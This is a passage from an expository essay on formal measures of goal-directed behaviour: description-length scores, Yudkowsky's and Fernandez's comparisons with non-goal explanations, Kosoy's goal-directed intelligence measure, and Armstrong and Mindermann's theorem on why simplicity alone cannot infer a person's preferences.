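Gurevich and Passmore found standard description length poorly suited to real suspicions. In one of their examples, Donna wins a lottery, and her connection to a man named John makes the result suspicious. Her win should have a shorter description than a stranger's, but there is no reason to expect this in a general-purpose language. They consider measuring descriptions relative to the facts of the situation. Shen makes a similar suggestion for a coin that repeats an earlier sequence, since even a complicated sequence is simple for someone who has seen it before. In both cases, the background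 facts are available independently of the new outcome, unlike the contents of the rigged language.

### Planets, crystals and copied digits

Charging for the target's description can also leave a very high score for something that has no goal. Suppose an astronomer records a planet's position on 1,000 nights, each time as one of 1,000 possible values. If the baseline treats the readings as independent and all values as equally likely, the record scores 9,966 bits under its indicator function. A program that computes the record from the law of gravity and the planet's starting position and speed might take 2,000 bits, and subtracting these leaves almost 8,000. Another 1,000 nights would add 9,966 bits to the score before the charge, while barely increasing the program's length.

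Shen explains that such programs are short because a computable law can't add much complexity to the state it starts from. The description of a lawful history therefore needs little more than the law, the starting state and the number of steps. But the starting state can itself be complex. Shen gives the example of a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at every step and loses its whole-number part. Recording whether the number is below one half at each step gives the binary digits of the starting number, so the history can be as random as a thousand coin flips even though the law is short.

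As with the ball, a baseline of lawful paths would remove almost all of the planet's score. A commenter under *Recognizing Intelligence* illustrates the difference between simplicity and design with a salt crystal shaped like a perfect dodecahedron, which would be clear evidence of design because salt naturally forms cubes. Both shapes have short descriptions, and both would keep a high score against a baseline of randomly placed atoms. We have to know how salt crystallizes to tell which shape is evidence of design.

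The charge can also fail in the other direction, by giving a low score to someone who did have a goal. Suppose someone copies a thousand random digits from a book without an error. The copyist wanted exactly that string, but its description is as long as the string, so the net score is about zero. If we find the book, we can describe the string as "the digits on page 40", and the score is nearly what it would be without the charge.

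The copyist's tools might also show that it has a purpose. Yudkowsky imagines finding an alien machine with perfectly meshing gears and superconducting cables. We would recognize design without knowing what the machine was for, because transmitting force is useful for many purposes. *Measuring Intelligence and Reverse Engineering Goals* similarly suggests judging an agent's intelligence by how well it achieves things that are useful for almost any goal, such as harnessing energy. This avoids having to measure how complex the final goal is to describe, but it doesn't identify that goal either.

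### Comparing the goal with other explanations

Yudkowsky added a condition that deals with the planet example. Mentioning a goal has to shorten the message, and there must be no better description that leaves out optimization. For instance, we don't need to say that a coin "always wants to come up heads", because we can say that it always comes up heads. Describing a thousand heads this way may save 950 bits compared with a fair coin, but none of that saving comes from saying what the coin wants.

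Fernandez makes the same comparison with two Python programs that predict the twitching robot. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world and computes which behavior maximizes the robot's indicator function. The second program is longer and predicts no better. Fernandez proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models it as a maximizer of expected utility.

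Fernandez's test is stricter than the measure of MacDermott and colleagues, which compares a goal only with uniform guessing and so gives the maximum score to a robot whose steering is jammed to the left. Under Fernandez's test, "always goes left" beats any explanation that mentions a goal.

A goal gives a shorter description than a list of steps when the steps vary but the result doesn't. Suppose the friend from the airport example makes 100 trips, with different roads closed each day. If each trip has eight possible routes, listing the ones taken requires 300 bits. For someone who has a map and knows the closures, "takes the fastest open route" is much shorter, and it also lets them predict the next trip. Yudkowsky says explanations by goals work best in this situation, where disturbances make the steps unpredictable but not the outcome.

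He also accepted that the condition depends on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict a person from the workings of the brain, without referring to goals. Fernandez allows for this by also measuring efficiency in time, not just length. We could predict a chess program's moves by working through its code by hand, but it is quicker to ask what we would do to win. Shah objected that for many people the best model of a laptop is that it pursues a goal, and asked whether they should worry about laptops taking over the world. Someone replied that a definition should count a mouse as an agent without implying that mice are dangerous, and that danger depends on how powerful an optimizer the best model describes.

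Comparing program lengths works well for the always-heads coin, but the result is less clear when the programs are almost the same length. For example, we can predict a ball's path either by applying forces step by step or by searching for the path with the least action. The two programs might differ by only a few bits, and switching programming languages could change which is shorter. Even the driver's route finder is both a mechanism and a description of a goal, and we can't decide which to call it from the program's length.

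### Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy's proposal avoids classifying programs. It asks how much harder it is to match an agent's performance than to state what the agent is trying to do. For a policy π, a utility function U and a set of beliefs ζ about the environment, let

g = (smallest K(π′) among policies π′ that do at least as well as π) − K(U) − D(ζ₀‖ζ)

"At least as well" means with an expected utility at least as high under the beliefs ζ. D is the relative entropy, and ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, which covers all computable environments and gives more weight to those with short descriptions. The policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if some choice of U and ζ gives a value that high. Subtracting D lowers the score for contrived beliefs, such as the belief that any departure from π leads to doom.

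An indicator function gives a policy almost no score here. Suppose U rewards an agent for doing exactly what π does. A policy that always takes the action U rewards does as well as π, and its program needs only U and a short instruction. The program's length is therefore at most K(U) plus a small constant, so g can't exceed that constant. A participant in the discussion of the proposal thought this would prevent any policy from scoring high, because the added instruction is so short. Kosoy replied that the limit applies only to the contrived indicator function, and that a policy can be far more complex than some other function that explains it.

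The measure also gives low scores to the planet and the always-heads coin, if we treat their behavior as policies. A policy always does as well as itself, so g is never more than K(π), which is small for both. The copyist scores low because describing its goal takes as many bits as describing a policy that achieves it.

High scores require a simple goal that is hard to achieve. Kosoy gives two ways to get them even though "the best policy for U and ζ" is itself a short description of the policy. The first relies on the Solomonoff prior, which is uncomputable even though every environment in it is computable, so there may be no program that matches the best policy for beliefs that broad. The second adds penalties for running time and memory to description length. Suppose an agent solves puzzles so varied that nobody could store the answers, and each puzzle requires a search through 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities.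 If each doubling of the running time adds one bit, the search adds about 100 bits to the policy's complexity but nothing to the goal's. The agent then scores about 100 bits, minus the penalty for its beliefs.

Kosoy notes that, for a fixed U and ζ, this is essentially Yudkowsky's measure with policies as the outcomes and a baseline that makes complex policies improbable. The 100 bits depend on the size of the penalty for running time, which Kosoy does not specify.

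### Inferring what a person wants

People often fail to get what they want, so an observer inferring their preferences has to allow for mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides a person's behavior into a *reward function* R, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains the person's skills and biases. A pair (p, R) is *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π.

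Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether preferring the simplest pair would solve the problem, and found three very simple ones that explain nothing:

- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero for everything
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
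- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function

The greedy planner's reward function is the indicator function that Shah used for the twitching robot, and the zero function is the one that troubled inverse reinforcement learning. The theorem is that all three pairs are within a constant c of the lowest possible complexity. For the greedy pair, the proof goes as follows:

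1. Take the shortest program for any compatible pair (p, R).
2. Apply p to R, which gives π.
3. Write a reward function that compares each action with the one π would take, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
4. Attach the greedy planner, which only has to look through the available actions for the one with the highest reward.

Steps 2 to 4 are short instructions that don't depend on the person. If they add at most c bits, the greedy pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair.

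The theorem assumes that the person's policy is deterministic and that the observer knows the policy and the environment completely. More observation therefore can't help, since every compatible pair already predicts everything the person would do. The theorem also assumes a "reasonable" language, in which the added instructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the true pair is just "0", and that defining a reasonable language is an open problem.

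The greedy pair can be within c bits of the minimum and still be much less probable than the true pair, because under a prior based on description length, c bits are a factor of 2ᶜ. If c is 20 and the true pair is the simplest, the true pair can be about a million times more probable. To conclude that Occam's razor favors the greedy pair, we also need the true pair to be well above the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this and argue for it, but don't prove it. They point out that a true account of a person has to include the size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy alone doesn't determine which of these differences are mistakes and which are preferences, and people from different cultures explain the same behavior differently.

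A second result doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any compatible pair (p, R), there is another in which the reward is −R and the planner reverses the reward's sign before applying p. The two minus signs cancel, so the behavior is the same and the description is only slightly longer. For example, the simplest explanation of someone who eats cheese every day may be that they like it and are good at getting it. If so, it is almost as simple to say that they hate it and are equally bad at avoiding it, and acting on the wrong explanation would give them the opposite of what they want.

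Armstrong and Mindermann considered several other ways to measure simplicity. Counting running time doesn't exclude the pair with zero reward, because its planner takes no longer to run than π. They argue that it doesn't exclude the greedy pair either if the planner can read the reward function's code and run π directly. Limiting only the reward function's complexity allows the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but an observer could divide the states into two groups and use a different one of these pairs in each.

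Kosoy has resisted the conclusion that preferences can't be inferred from behavior, and conjectured that for sufficiently intelligent agents, any two utility functions that explain their behavior well would imply nearly the same actions. Kosoy later thought the formal statement was probably false, though another version might work. The measure does exclude the greedy pair, partly through simplicity and partly because it covers only agents that do well by their own utility functions. That restriction leaves out the person who hates cheese and keeps failing to avoid it.

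Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a *normative assumption*, an assumption about rationality or preferences that we can't infer from observation. They think people must share many such assumptions, because we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational.

In one example that uses the agent's internal workings, Alice is playing poker and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want Bob's money and think she will probably win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think she will probably lose because he seems confident. Calling is rational in both cases, even though the two reward functions are opposites. If Alice were a program, we could check whether it calls when its estimated chance of winning is above or below one half, and whether that estimate comes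 from the cards or from Bob's behavior. But this works only if the variable labeled as the chance of winning represents that chance, and a human brain has no labeled variables.
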